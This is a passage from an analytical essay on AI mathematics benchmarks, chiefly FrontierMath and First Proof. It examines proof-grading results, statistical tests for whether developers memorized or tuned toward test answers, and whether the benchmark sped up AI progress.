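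The audit also upset predictions for Tier 4. In May 2026, when the record was below 40%, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* considered a best score of 60–70% by the end of the year most likely and gave 90% or more a 4% chance. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% less than four months later. The market's rules allowed for a switch to a corrected set of comparable difficulty, so traders could have taken the errors into account. But the corrections alone can't explain a perfect score, because GPT-5.5 reached only 73% on the corrected tier and newer models solved the rest.

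### From short answers to proofs

Much mathematical research consists of proofs, which FrontierMath does not grade. The first high scores came from models that failed olympiad problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, described the model's 29% score as progress on short-answer problems that require deep background knowledge and precise computation. Epoch found that the model was helpful for research but had limited creativity and trouble with citations.

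The First Proof project tests research ability more directly. Its organizers collect problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not yet published, and experts grade AI systems' proofs. Nature described the June 2026 round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes that round. The organizers gave four AI systems ten problems and up to 24 hours. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran the systems themselves and sent each solution to two or three referees under a random animal name. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. OpenAI and Anthropic had donated money to the project, but the organizers published the problems, solutions,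 referee reports and costs.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of the ten problems, and running it on all ten cost $117. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that mainly uses the same OpenAI model but can also consult other models, solved six for $3,186. Server errors prevented it from answering another problem, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved without the scaffold. A system from UCLA solved five problems, and a system from Princeton solved one. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten.

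One problem they found difficult shows that giving an answer can be much easier than proving it. The problem starts with a set of weights that add up to 1, each switched on independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the switched-on weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

Two simple examples rule out most of the larger values of p. If there are two equal weights and p is between 1/2 and 1, both weights have to be on, and the chance of that is p², which is less than p. If there are three equal weights and p is between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two have to be on, which is also too unlikely. When p is 0.4, for example, the chance is only 0.352. This leaves the values up to 1/3, together with 1/2 and 1. Mathematicians suspect that the inequality holds for all of them, but nobody has proved it. Aleksa Milojević and Benny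 Sudakov, who wrote the problem, proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system both offered proofs for the whole range up to 1/3. The referees rejected both because each relied on two supposedly known results that do not appear in the papers the system cited. ProofCouncil made a narrower claim, and its proof passed. It proved the inequality for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that seems to be new. In a short-answer test, a model could have worked through the two easy examples, answered "1/3", and received full credit if that was the answer on file.

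The referees saw similar faults elsewhere. AI systems tended to write out the routine steps at length and hurry past the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem, supposedly from one of Guth's own papers, that was essentially the statement it had to prove. On another problem, ProofCouncil's solution was correct but followed a published paper almost line by line in places without citing it.

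The time people had needed for a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had worked for four to five months on the result behind their problem, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it for $11. Guth had spent about two weeks on his, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. The mathematician Daniel Litt had suggested something like this in January, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. "Jagged" means very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder.

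Persistence may be part of the reason. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, describes an AI system that succeeded with an approach the people who wrote the problem had considered and found too tedious. But ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about random processes showed more than persistence. It used a different argument from the human one, reached a stronger intermediate result, and impressed all three referees.

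The organizers had kept only problems that several leading models had failed to solve in preliminary tests of up to 30 minutes. The results therefore understate how often AI could prove a typical short research result.

### Did FrontierMath scores predict the proofs?

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported a third round with ten new problems, whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. Wrong answers received negative marks. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, now built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Ignoring faults in citation and writing, each problem was solved by at least one system. A system built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made major errors on all ten.

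FrontierMath had put these models in the same order, so someone who knew only their scores could have guessed which would do well. On version 2 of Tier 4, Astra scored 97.6% and Kimi K3 scored 39%. The reviewers judged the Kimi system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31% on version 1 of Tier 4 and would probably have scored well above 39% on the corrected version 2.

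FrontierMath scores were less useful for predicting how well a system would do on First Proof. Kimi K3 solved more than a third of Tier 4, but the system built on it did not produce one acceptable proof. Astra solved almost all of Tier 4 but failed three of First Proof's problems. FrontierMath could no longer measure improvements to Astra, while First Proof could still distinguish Astra alone from Astra in a better scaffold. But First Proof is a coarse test because it has only ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five in June and Astra solved seven in October, but the problems were different, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

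First Proof also graded citations and exposition, which FrontierMath doesn't measure. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. A mathematician who wants to build on a result needs to understand the argument and know where its parts come from.

### Open problems

People had already solved every problem in FrontierMath and First Proof. A stricter test is whether AI can solve problems that no person has solved. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. But GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. At the time, the best single-run score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 was 29%.

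Seven months later, an OpenAI model did solve a famous Erdős problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model disproved the conjecture. Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof to *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without hesitation". The record on Tier 4 was still 39.6% at the time, so anyone judging by the benchmark would have had little reason to expect such a result.

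In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten more open problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a public list of Erdős problems, considered the solutions more significant than the May result. The proofs were written in Lean, but mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem and judge how much the result mattered.

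Despite these successes, AI cannot solve open problems on demand. Astra scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. But a new result does not always require much computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied another set of new results in October, estimated that the average result had taken as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It also gave figures on how many problems the model had attempted, which developers had seldom published.

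Meanwhile, mathematicians were using AI more in their own work. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. An acknowledgment can cover anything from polishing the English to finding the central idea, so the 6% of August preprints that credited AI with a substantial research contribution are better evidence of its mathematical ability.

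## Did laboratories train or tune their models toward FrontierMath?

There is no public sign that OpenAI or any other developer trained a model on large numbers of FrontierMath solutions, and several kinds of evidence make it unlikely. Training that raised a score by only a few points could still have gone unnoticed. There is much less evidence about whether developers trained on similar problems, used FrontierMath scores to choose among models, or used the benchmark to set research priorities. An OpenAI researcher denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o1 or o3, but OpenAI does not seem to have said the same about any later model.

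### OpenAI's account of o1 and o3

In January 2025, during the argument over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese expanded on his earlier statement that the benchmark was well protected against contamination. He wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said the company had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's scores only after choosing the version to announce.

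If this account is accurate, it rules out most of what critics suspected. OpenAI could not have trained on files it did not yet have, or chosen a model version based on scores nobody had seen. If the data did not guide development at all, OpenAI also did not write training problems to imitate it.

The dates make the account plausible. Epoch AI says OpenAI used the set dated November 26, 2024 for o3, which was 24 days before the o3 livestream. OpenAI may have received some of the 180 problems earlier, but it had little time to build a model around them.

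McAleese had an interest in defending his employer, and no outsider has checked his claims. But they were specific, and many of his colleagues would have known if they were false.

His account says when OpenAI chose the model, but it also leaves out how OpenAI chose the test settings, namely the amount of computation and the method of combining answers. OpenAI could have tried several settings on FrontierMath and announced the best result. Nobody has shown that it did, but settings probably explain most of the difference between o3's 25% and the 10% that Epoch measured later, so they mattered more to the 25% score than the choice of version.

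The argument from timing doesn't apply to later models. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had held FrontierMath problems and solutions for more than eight months. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2's results reflected general reasoning ability is about the model's abilities, and leaves open whether OpenAI trained it on anything related to FrontierMath and how often OpenAI ran the test during development.

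### Scores on shared and held-out problems

Epoch gave OpenAI the solutions to most of the secret problems, which can be called the shared problems, and held out the solutions to the rest. A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Tier | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
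|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | about 123 of 237 (52%) | about 22 of 53 (42%) | about 20% |

The last column comes from Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples. It gives the probability of a gap at least this unlikely, in either direction, if both groups were equally hard for the model. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%.

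On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. After testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had learned the particular test problems instead of the general skill. Only GPT-5.4 Pro, on Tiers 1–3, did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the pattern that training on the solutions would produce. Epoch AI reported that neither of that model's gaps was statistically significant.

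Epoch does not seem to have published the same breakdown for o3, the standard GPT-5, or any OpenAI model after GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch could not have broken down o3's 25% score at the time, because it had not yet finished the held-out set. A breakdown for the released o3 would reveal little, because the model solved only about 29 of the 290 problems. About five of those should be held-out problems, and a difference of two or three could easily be luck.

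### How large a gap would show?

Even for a stronger model, the comparison can detect only a large effect. If a model solves a share p of the problems, and the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ problems, chance typically moves the gap between its two scores by

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

For p = 0.5 and groups of 237 and 53, the standard error of the gap is 7.6 percentage points. A gap must be about twice that, or 15 points, to be statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tiers 1–3 was 10 points.

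A 15-point gap would require a model to have memorized the answers to about 36 shared problems that it could not otherwise solve. Memorizing 12 such answers would raise its score on the shared problems by five points, which Epoch probably could not distinguish from luck. The comparison can therefore rule out large-scale memorization but not a small amount.

The held-out problems are also harder on average, since about 62% of them are probably in Tier 3, compared with about 35% of the rest. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 60% of the Tier 1 and 2 problems and 35% of the Tier 3 problems, which would match its overall score of 50%. The difference in tiers alone would then produce a gap of about seven points. Epoch has not published this model's score for each tier, so this calculation is only an illustration, but the harder problems, rather than memorization, may explain much of the 10-point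 gap.

On Tier 4, the gap between shared and held-out problems has to be about twice as large. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If 14 of those had been shared and 4 held out, the gap would have been 30 points, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If 13 had been shared and 5 held out, the gap would have been 21 points, with a probability of 23%.

### Why did the models do better on the held-out Tier 4 problems?

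GPT-5.2 Pro's gap on Tier 4 would be statistically significant by itself, but it is the opposite of what memorization would produce. Having a problem's solution can hardly make a model worse at it, so the 20 held-out problems were probably easier for AI systems or contained fewer of the errors that Epoch later found. Luck may also have contributed. The three models' results are not independent confirmations, because all three models took the same 48 problems and tended to solve the same ones.

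If the held-out problems are easier, the difference in difficulty could also hide some memorization. Suppose a model without access to the solutions would solve 10% of the shared problems and 50% of the held-out ones. If training on the solutions raised its score on the shared problems to 18%, its results would match GPT-5.2 Pro's. Epoch was right that it had found no evidence of over-fitting, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that there was none.

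Epoch could improve the test by publishing the same breakdown for Google's and Anthropic's models, since those companies never received the solutions. If their models also did much better on the 20 held-out problems, the difference in difficulty would explain OpenAI's results. If their models did about equally well on both groups, OpenAI's results would be harder to explain. It would be most suspicious if the other companies' models showed an even larger advantage on the held-out problems than OpenAI's did.

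By September 2026, scores were too high for this kind of comparison. GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reported 98%, failed only one of the 41 secret Tier 4 problems, which left almost no room for a gap. But such a high score is also evidence that memorization wasn't needed. Epoch should still be withholding the solutions to between 13 and 20 of the problems from OpenAI. Even if Astra's one failure was among those problems, it solved at least 92% of them.

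### Would a model that knew the answers have failed so often?

OpenAI had solutions to 82% of the secret problems in Tiers 1–3 and 58% of those in Tier 4, so a model that had memorized all the shared solutions would have scored at least that high. The best scores that OpenAI quoted on version 1 were 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 and 39.6% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had solutions to.

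If a model had weakly memorized an answer, many attempts should produce it even if a single attempt did not. In 32 runs on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 solved 134 different problems. Even if all of these were shared problems, it never solved the other 103 of the 237 shared problems. If it solved shared and held-out problems at the same rate, it left about 127 shared problems unsolved. It also failed in another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and OpenAI probably had the solutions to about eight of them.

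These runs put a tighter limit on how many answers GPT-5 could have memorized than any single score does, although Greg Burnham of Epoch AI did not design them to detect memorization. The same reasoning applies to all 127 runs that Burnham pooled, more than half of which used OpenAI models. Across those runs, the models solved 165 problems, which leaves at least 72 shared problems that none of them solved.

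These numbers do not rule out subtler effects. A model trained on a written solution might retain the method but not the final answer, and so have a better chance of solving the problem again.

### Wrong answers as a test of memory

The errors in version 1 offer another way to look for memorization, because some of the flawed problems had wrong stored answers. A model that had memorized those answers would have received credit for repeating them, then lost that credit after Epoch corrected them.

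GPT-5.5 had 13 more correct answers on Tier 4 in version 2 of FrontierMath, which corrected errors in version 1. Those errors had lowered its score, as one would expect if it worked out its answers. If it had memorized many of the wrong answers, its score should have fallen when they were corrected.

This inference depends on what Epoch changed in each problem:

- If Epoch changed only the stored answer, a model that had memorized the old answer would lose the point.
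- If Epoch reworded an ambiguous problem and kept the answer, the model would get credit both before and after.
- If Epoch repaired a faulty grading program, a model that had memorized the right answer could gain a point, just like a model that had worked it out.
- If Epoch changed both the statement and the answer, a model that recognized the old problem might repeat the old answer, or it might notice the change and solve the new problem. A correct answer would therefore not prove that it had never seen the original.

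Epoch AI reports how many problems it corrected in each tier but not how many corrections fall into each of these groups. The rise in GPT-5.5's score is therefore good evidence against large-scale memorization but provides little evidence about whether the model memorized a handful of problems.

The clearest individual case is a misstated public sample problem, which several models solved correctly as written. A model reciting the published solution would have given the official answer instead. Epoch AI does not name the models, so the case does not clear any particular developer.

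Epoch could run a much more sensitive test with its existing records by counting how often OpenAI's models gave the same wrong answers that Epoch had mistakenly stored as correct. Unrelated mistakes rarely match on FrontierMath, so even five or six matches would be suspicious, while comparing shared and held-out problems can't detect a difference that small. Epoch would have to make the same count for Google's and Anthropic's models, because a model can independently make the same mistake as a problem's author. Epoch does not seem to have published such a count.

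### How the models reached their answers

The models' written reasoning is also evidence about individual problems. A model that had learned the official solution would probably follow it, but mathematicians who read the models' work often found that it used a different method. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, had written two others that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved earlier. Epoch AI reports that both solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts that Pantone had not intended.

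After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, Hass suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. It could not have done so just by memorizing the original answer. Changing a problem in this way is a very good check for memorization because it doesn't require knowing what was in the training data, but Epoch reported it for only one problem.

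A model can also benefit from published mathematics without any leak from the benchmark. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one Tier 4 problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. Withholding solutions does not prevent this, because the preprint was public before the problem was written.

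Whether this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Terence Tao, describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a full solution that is already in the literature. Toward the other, it combines known results in ways that can amount to real research. GPT-5.4 Pro's use of the preprint falls somewhere between. A human mathematician would get credit for finding the preprint, and FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, but the solution is weaker evidence of original reasoning than the problem's author intended.

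### Models built without the solutions

Google and Anthropic did not receive the secret solutions, yet their models sometimes beat OpenAI's. In January 2026, before GPT-5.2 Pro set a new record, The Decoder listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 19% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, at 17%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, while the next OpenAI model scored 83%.

A developer therefore did not need OpenAI's access to get a high score. The results also make it hard to argue that this access gave OpenAI a large and lasting advantage on the test, since any advantage must have been smaller than the ordinary differences between the companies' models.

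This evidence does not show that OpenAI gained nothing. Its scores might have been a few points lower without the solutions, and rivals overtook it for only part of the period. The evidence is also weakest for the early months, when OpenAI's lead was largest. In Epoch's tests in 2025, o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% on Tiers 1–3, while a June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10%, although Epoch counted 21 of Gemini's 290 problems as wrong because of server errors. On the 23 problems that Epoch used in its human competition, however, the two models solved the same five. If o4-mini had been trained on many of the answers, it should have solved some problems that Gemini could not.

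ChatGPT Agent solved fourteen problems that no other system had. This could look suspicious, because OpenAI had most of the solutions and carried out the system's 16 runs, which Epoch AI then graded. Burnham's explanation was that ChatGPT Agent could search the web, which none of the other models could do, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure published results.

Counting how many of the fourteen were shared problems would help only a little. About 82% of the secret problems in Tiers 1–3 are shared, so 11 or 12 of the fourteen would probably be shared anyway, and all fourteen would be shared by chance about 6% of the time. Finding several held-out problems among them would be more informative, because it would show that the system could solve problems other models could not, without having the solutions.

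### Training on similar problems

None of the tests for memorized answers can show whether a developer trained on problems written to resemble FrontierMath's. A model trained on such problems would improve on both shared and held-out problems, work out its answers instead of recalling them, and lose no points when Epoch corrected old answers. Google and Anthropic could have done this as easily as OpenAI, using the published sample problems as a guide.

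Commissioning similar problems would also have been a better use of money than training on the benchmark itself, because 300 problems are very few for training. If each new problem cost the $300 to $1,000 that Epoch reportedly paid for its own, a developer could commission 3,000 for between $900,000 and $3 million and still have an uncontaminated test. McAleese's account implies that OpenAI did not do this for o1 or o3. Neither OpenAI nor its rivals seem to have said whether they did it for later models.

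Developers also had a good reason to collect problems of this kind even if they had no interest in FrontierMath. In one common method of training reasoning models, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The method works best on hard questions with a single checkable answer. FrontierMath uses that format so that a program can grade the answers, which this training method also requires. Even if a developer's training questions resembled FrontierMath problems, that would not prove that the developer had copied them.

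A model's performance on proofs is indirect evidence of how it was trained. A model trained almost entirely on short-answer questions should do well on FrontierMath and poorly on proofs, as the models of early 2025 did. o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own test, but the public version could not solve recent olympiad problems. This pattern doesn't show that developers targeted FrontierMath in particular, because older short-answer competitions such as AIME encouraged the same kind of training.

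By 2026, the pattern had mostly disappeared. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten research problems in First Proof's October round, which required full proofs. Practice on short-answer questions may have helped, but however OpenAI trained the model, its skill was not limited to FrontierMath's format.

### Choosing models by their scores

OpenAI had a strong reason not to train on FrontierMath. It had paid for the benchmark, and a test loses its value to a developer once the answers are in the training data. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch made a similar point in January 2025, writing that AI labs benefit greatly from having uncontaminated test sets.

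The same argument makes it more likely that OpenAI used the scores to guide its work. A developer wants an uncontaminated test because it can rely on the results when deciding which version of a model to keep or which training method to develop further. The verbal agreement with Epoch, as Besiroglu described it, did not forbid using the scores this way.

Critics suggested that OpenAI might tune its system toward FrontierMath through a second model that rates each step of an argument. Some reasoning systems use such a model to drop unpromising approaches early. A developer could try several versions of it on FrontierMath and keep the one that picked out correct solutions most reliably. The benchmark would then have shaped the system even though none of its problems entered the training data. The critics had no evidence that OpenAI had done this.

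OpenAI ran the test repeatedly on models it announced or released. It tested o3 and o3-mini, ran ChatGPT Agent on it 16 times, and probably produced the scores for GPT-5 and its smaller versions. Tuning toward the test would mean also testing unfinished models and acting on the results, but OpenAI has not published a list of its internal runs. Since late 2025, the scores on its launch pages have apparently come from Epoch, so they are even weaker evidence of what OpenAI does internally.

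Choosing models by their FrontierMath scores would barely show in the results. GPT-5's repeated runs give an estimate of how much luck could add to a score. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the expected number of problems solved. That is also the variance of a single attempt, which measures how much the result differs from run to run. GPT-5's second run added about 16 problems, so the variance of its single-run total is about 16, and the total typically varies by about √16 = 4 problems (1.4 percentage points).

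If a developer tested ten equally good versions of a model and kept the one with the highest score, luck would add about six problems, or two percentage points, because the best of ten random results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The inflation would be somewhat larger if the versions had different strengths and weaknesses, but still far below the 15 points that a comparison of shared and held-out problems can detect. A version that really was better at mathematics would do better on the held-out problems too.

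The errors in version 1 are weak evidence that OpenAI did not study the benchmark very closely. Epoch still knew of very few of them in October 2025. If an OpenAI team had examined its models' failures one by one, it would probably have noticed that strong models kept giving the same unexpected answer, and could have told Epoch. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI looked that closely, or someone did and Epoch did not hear about it. But a developer can choose between two models by their total scores without reading any problems, so the undetected errors are little evidence either way about that kind of use.

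### Research priorities

A developer might also have decided to work harder on mathematics because FrontierMath was prominent and scores were low. OpenAI's behavior is consistent with this, since it paid for the benchmark, commissioned a harder tier, and gave the scores more space in its launches over time.

The strengths of OpenAI's models are also consistent with training or tuning toward FrontierMath. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index for mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Anthropic did not have the access to FrontierMath that OpenAI had.

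However, other explanations fit just as well. OpenAI may have paid for FrontierMath because it already cared about mathematics, in which case the benchmark did not cause that interest. It has said that it values mathematics as a sign of general reasoning ability. It could also have been aiming at other tests. At the top of its page for Astra, OpenAI listed results on FrontierMath and four other benchmarks, which covered puzzles, science, programming and the automation of office work.

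Public scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Dated internal records could be, such as a log of the unreleased models that OpenAI ran on FrontierMath, or a planning document that set a target score and assigned people and computing power to reaching it.

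## Could building the benchmark have sped up AI mathematics?

FrontierMath may have helped OpenAI improve its models' mathematics sooner, though probably by a few weeks at most. A good test can speed up research, and Google has described using its own tests this way. But OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems itself for around a million dollars or less, and AI progress had begun to speed up before FrontierMath came out.

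### The critics' argument

When the contractor meemi complained on LessWrong about OpenAI's access to the problems, one reader asked what harm it did. The reader wrote that developers already had plenty of hard problems to train on, and that if OpenAI had faked o3's score, that would slow AI progress. The commenter plex replied that very hard, high-quality benchmarks are much scarcer than training data and matter more for progress. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, but plex thought they had given OpenAI an unusually important number to optimize, which would bring dangerous systems closer.

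For plex to be right, four things must be true. OpenAI must have used the problems during research, not only to announce results. The scores must have led it to better decisions. Those decisions must have made its models better at mathematics in general, not just at this test. OpenAI must also have had no other test that would have worked as well.

An OpenAI researcher denied that FrontierMath had guided o1 or o3, but the company doesn't seem to have said the same about later models. For those, the argument that the benchmark could have sped up progress depends on how useful its problems would have been.

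### Testing many small experiments

Much of AI research is trying changes to a model and keeping those that work. A score for a finished model shows a developer how much progress it has made. A developer that has the answers can also score dozens of small or half-trained models, find out which changes helped, and use them in its next large model. One commenter on LessWrong thought that a private benchmark would be fine if Epoch AI ran it only on new releases, but that letting OpenAI run it whenever it wanted could plausibly help the company build better systems faster.

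The advantage comes partly from being able to run the test many times. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the secret problems in Tiers 1–3. Judging by GPT-5's repeated runs, a single score on a set of that size varies by about 1.5 percentage points by chance. A researcher who ran two versions of a model once each would need a difference of about four points to trust the result, but with sixteen runs of each, about one point would be enough. Most useful changes to a model are small, so a developer that can repeat the test will catch improvements too small to detect from one official score.

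FrontierMath was a poor test for small models, at least at first. A model that scores 2% solves about five of the 237 problems. A change that made it a tenth better would add only about half a problem, which even sixteen runs would not reliably detect. Commenters thought most of the benefit would come from trying out new designs on small models, where the test worked worst. It became more useful as models improved. By August 2025, even GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 9.6%.

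The errors in version 1 weakened the test further. About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were flawed, which would leave roughly 136 sound ones among the 237. If a change let a model solve another 5% of the solvable problems, its total would rise by about seven problems instead of twelve.

Another commenter asked why OpenAI couldn't set aside some of its own training problems as a test. The essay's author doubted that this would work as well. If OpenAI already had thousands of hard problems with checked answers, it could easily have held back 300, but if its problems were mostly at the level of school competitions, FrontierMath gave it something new.

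The best evidence that tests like these help research comes from Google DeepMind. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a set of olympiad-level tests that researchers built there. One has 400 problems with short answers, which experts took from past contests and altered so that models could not rely on memory. Another has 60 problems that require proofs. The researchers ran many unreleased models on the harder half of the proof problems and had people grade the results. They say the two tests played a "crucial role" in developing the system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

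Google's example supports the critics' account of how research works, because Google scored unreleased models on a hard private test and its researchers believed the test helped. But the researchers had an interest in presenting their tests as important, and they did not estimate how much longer the work would have taken without them. The example also weakens the case against FrontierMath in particular, because Google built the tests it needed without Epoch's problems.

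### Checking a system that grades reasoning

Critics also worried that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to improve a second model that grades steps of reasoning. When a system generates many solutions, a good grader can do better than a majority vote because it can pick out a correct answer that appeared only once.

GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. It would get that score with a perfect grader choosing among its attempts, compared with about 29% if the grader chose at random. A developer with the answers could measure how much of this 17-point gap its grader closed, then adjust the grader and try again.

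Only problems that a model solves some of the time are useful for testing a grader, because if every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, it makes no difference which one the grader picks. The 17-point gap means that GPT-5 solved at least 49 problems on some attempts but not others. OpenAI would have had the answers to about 40 of those, which is enough to distinguish a good grader from a bad one but too few to compare two good ones precisely.

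Final answers also don't show which step of an argument went wrong, so someone has to grade the reasoning to find out. Google had experts grade solutions to its 30 hardest proof problems from 0 to 7, and Luong and colleagues turned 1,000 of these graded solutions into a test for automatic graders. Most of the value came from the experts' grades, which FrontierMath does not include. Even the mathematicians' full written solutions, if OpenAI received them, would only partly replace such grades, because a correct solution may use a completely different approach.

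### A number for rivals to beat

The public scores could have affected developers that never saw the problems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, says companies use benchmarks in their marketing to attract customers and investors. It also cites work arguing that benchmarks have helped turn AI research into a kind of sport. On this view, o3's score of 25% gave other companies a target.

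A mathematician's blog post, *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, makes the objection more bluntly. It calls the benchmark "extremely dangerous" because it is attractive to AI developers and will motivate them to make AI more capable. The post also accuses the mathematicians who wrote the problems of lacking wisdom, and says that studying AI will make it only safe enough for people to accept. The author wants to ban all AI development and delete all machine-learning code.

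This objection would apply even if OpenAI had never received any of the problems. The LessWrong critics mainly wanted Epoch to keep the test away from developers, but a secret test could still motivate developers because its scores would be public. The post offers no evidence that any developer changed its plans because of FrontierMath.

A very low score may also discourage developers. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which someone designs a benchmark and a laboratory directs its effort in response. In the model, a test question is a useful incentive only if effort can improve the result. Applied to FrontierMath, this suggests that the o3 announcement mattered more to rivals than the release of the test six weeks earlier. While every model scored below 2%, nobody could tell whether the problems were within reach, but OpenAI's announcement suggested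 that they were.

There is little evidence of rivals' interest in FrontierMath. xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, and Google commissioned Epoch's study of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. But Luong and colleagues at Google mention FrontierMath as an example of a test that relies on matching final answers, a method they consider not entirely reliable because it could reward good guessing. They chose olympiad proofs as their own goal. Developers had strong reasons to compete at mathematics even without FrontierMath, since the olympiad offered more publicity than any benchmark.

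### Do benchmarks steer developers?

Researchers widely believe that AI developers optimize for benchmarks. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), a study of how a few benchmarks come to dominate the field, says that "what is measured tends to be optimized". *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that developers fit their models' designs and training so closely to benchmarks that the scores lose much of their meaning.

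That claim partly conflicts with the worry about acceleration. If a model only learns to do well on a test, its score rises but its general ability doesn't, and nobody gets dangerous AI any sooner. FrontierMath could have sped up AI mathematics only if working toward it also taught models other mathematics. This remains possible, since models did become much better at proofs by 2026.

It is much harder to measure how much a particular benchmark changed what developers did, because nobody can observe the same companies without it. Dave, Truong and colleagues give this as one reason for using a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). It has six simulated AI developers, along with customers, funders, a regulator and the media. Each month the developers divide their budgets, partly according to which skills they think the benchmarks reward. Because the designers built this behavior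 in, the simulation can show what might follow from it but not that real developers behave this way. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. If access to the questions greatly helped developers, benchmarks with private questions should take longer to saturate, but the study found little sign of this. The comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It also can't isolate the effect of giving one developer the answers, since the study sorted benchmarks only into public and private.

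In the same study, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Few of them were nearly as hard as FrontierMath, but without it OpenAI would still have had other ways to measure its models' progress.

### What a replacement would have cost

Soon after the argument began, a LessWrong commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million. The commenter assumed that the benchmark had about 1,000 problems, but Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300. The table repeats the calculation with 300 problems.

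| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project leader, seven months | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Fee per problem | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Contractors at $2,000 a month for three months | None | 10 | 60 |
| Added overhead | None | 30% | 50% |
| Total for 1,000 problems | $400,000 | $860,000 | $2.2 million |
| Total for 300 problems | $190,000 | $400,000 | $1.1 million |

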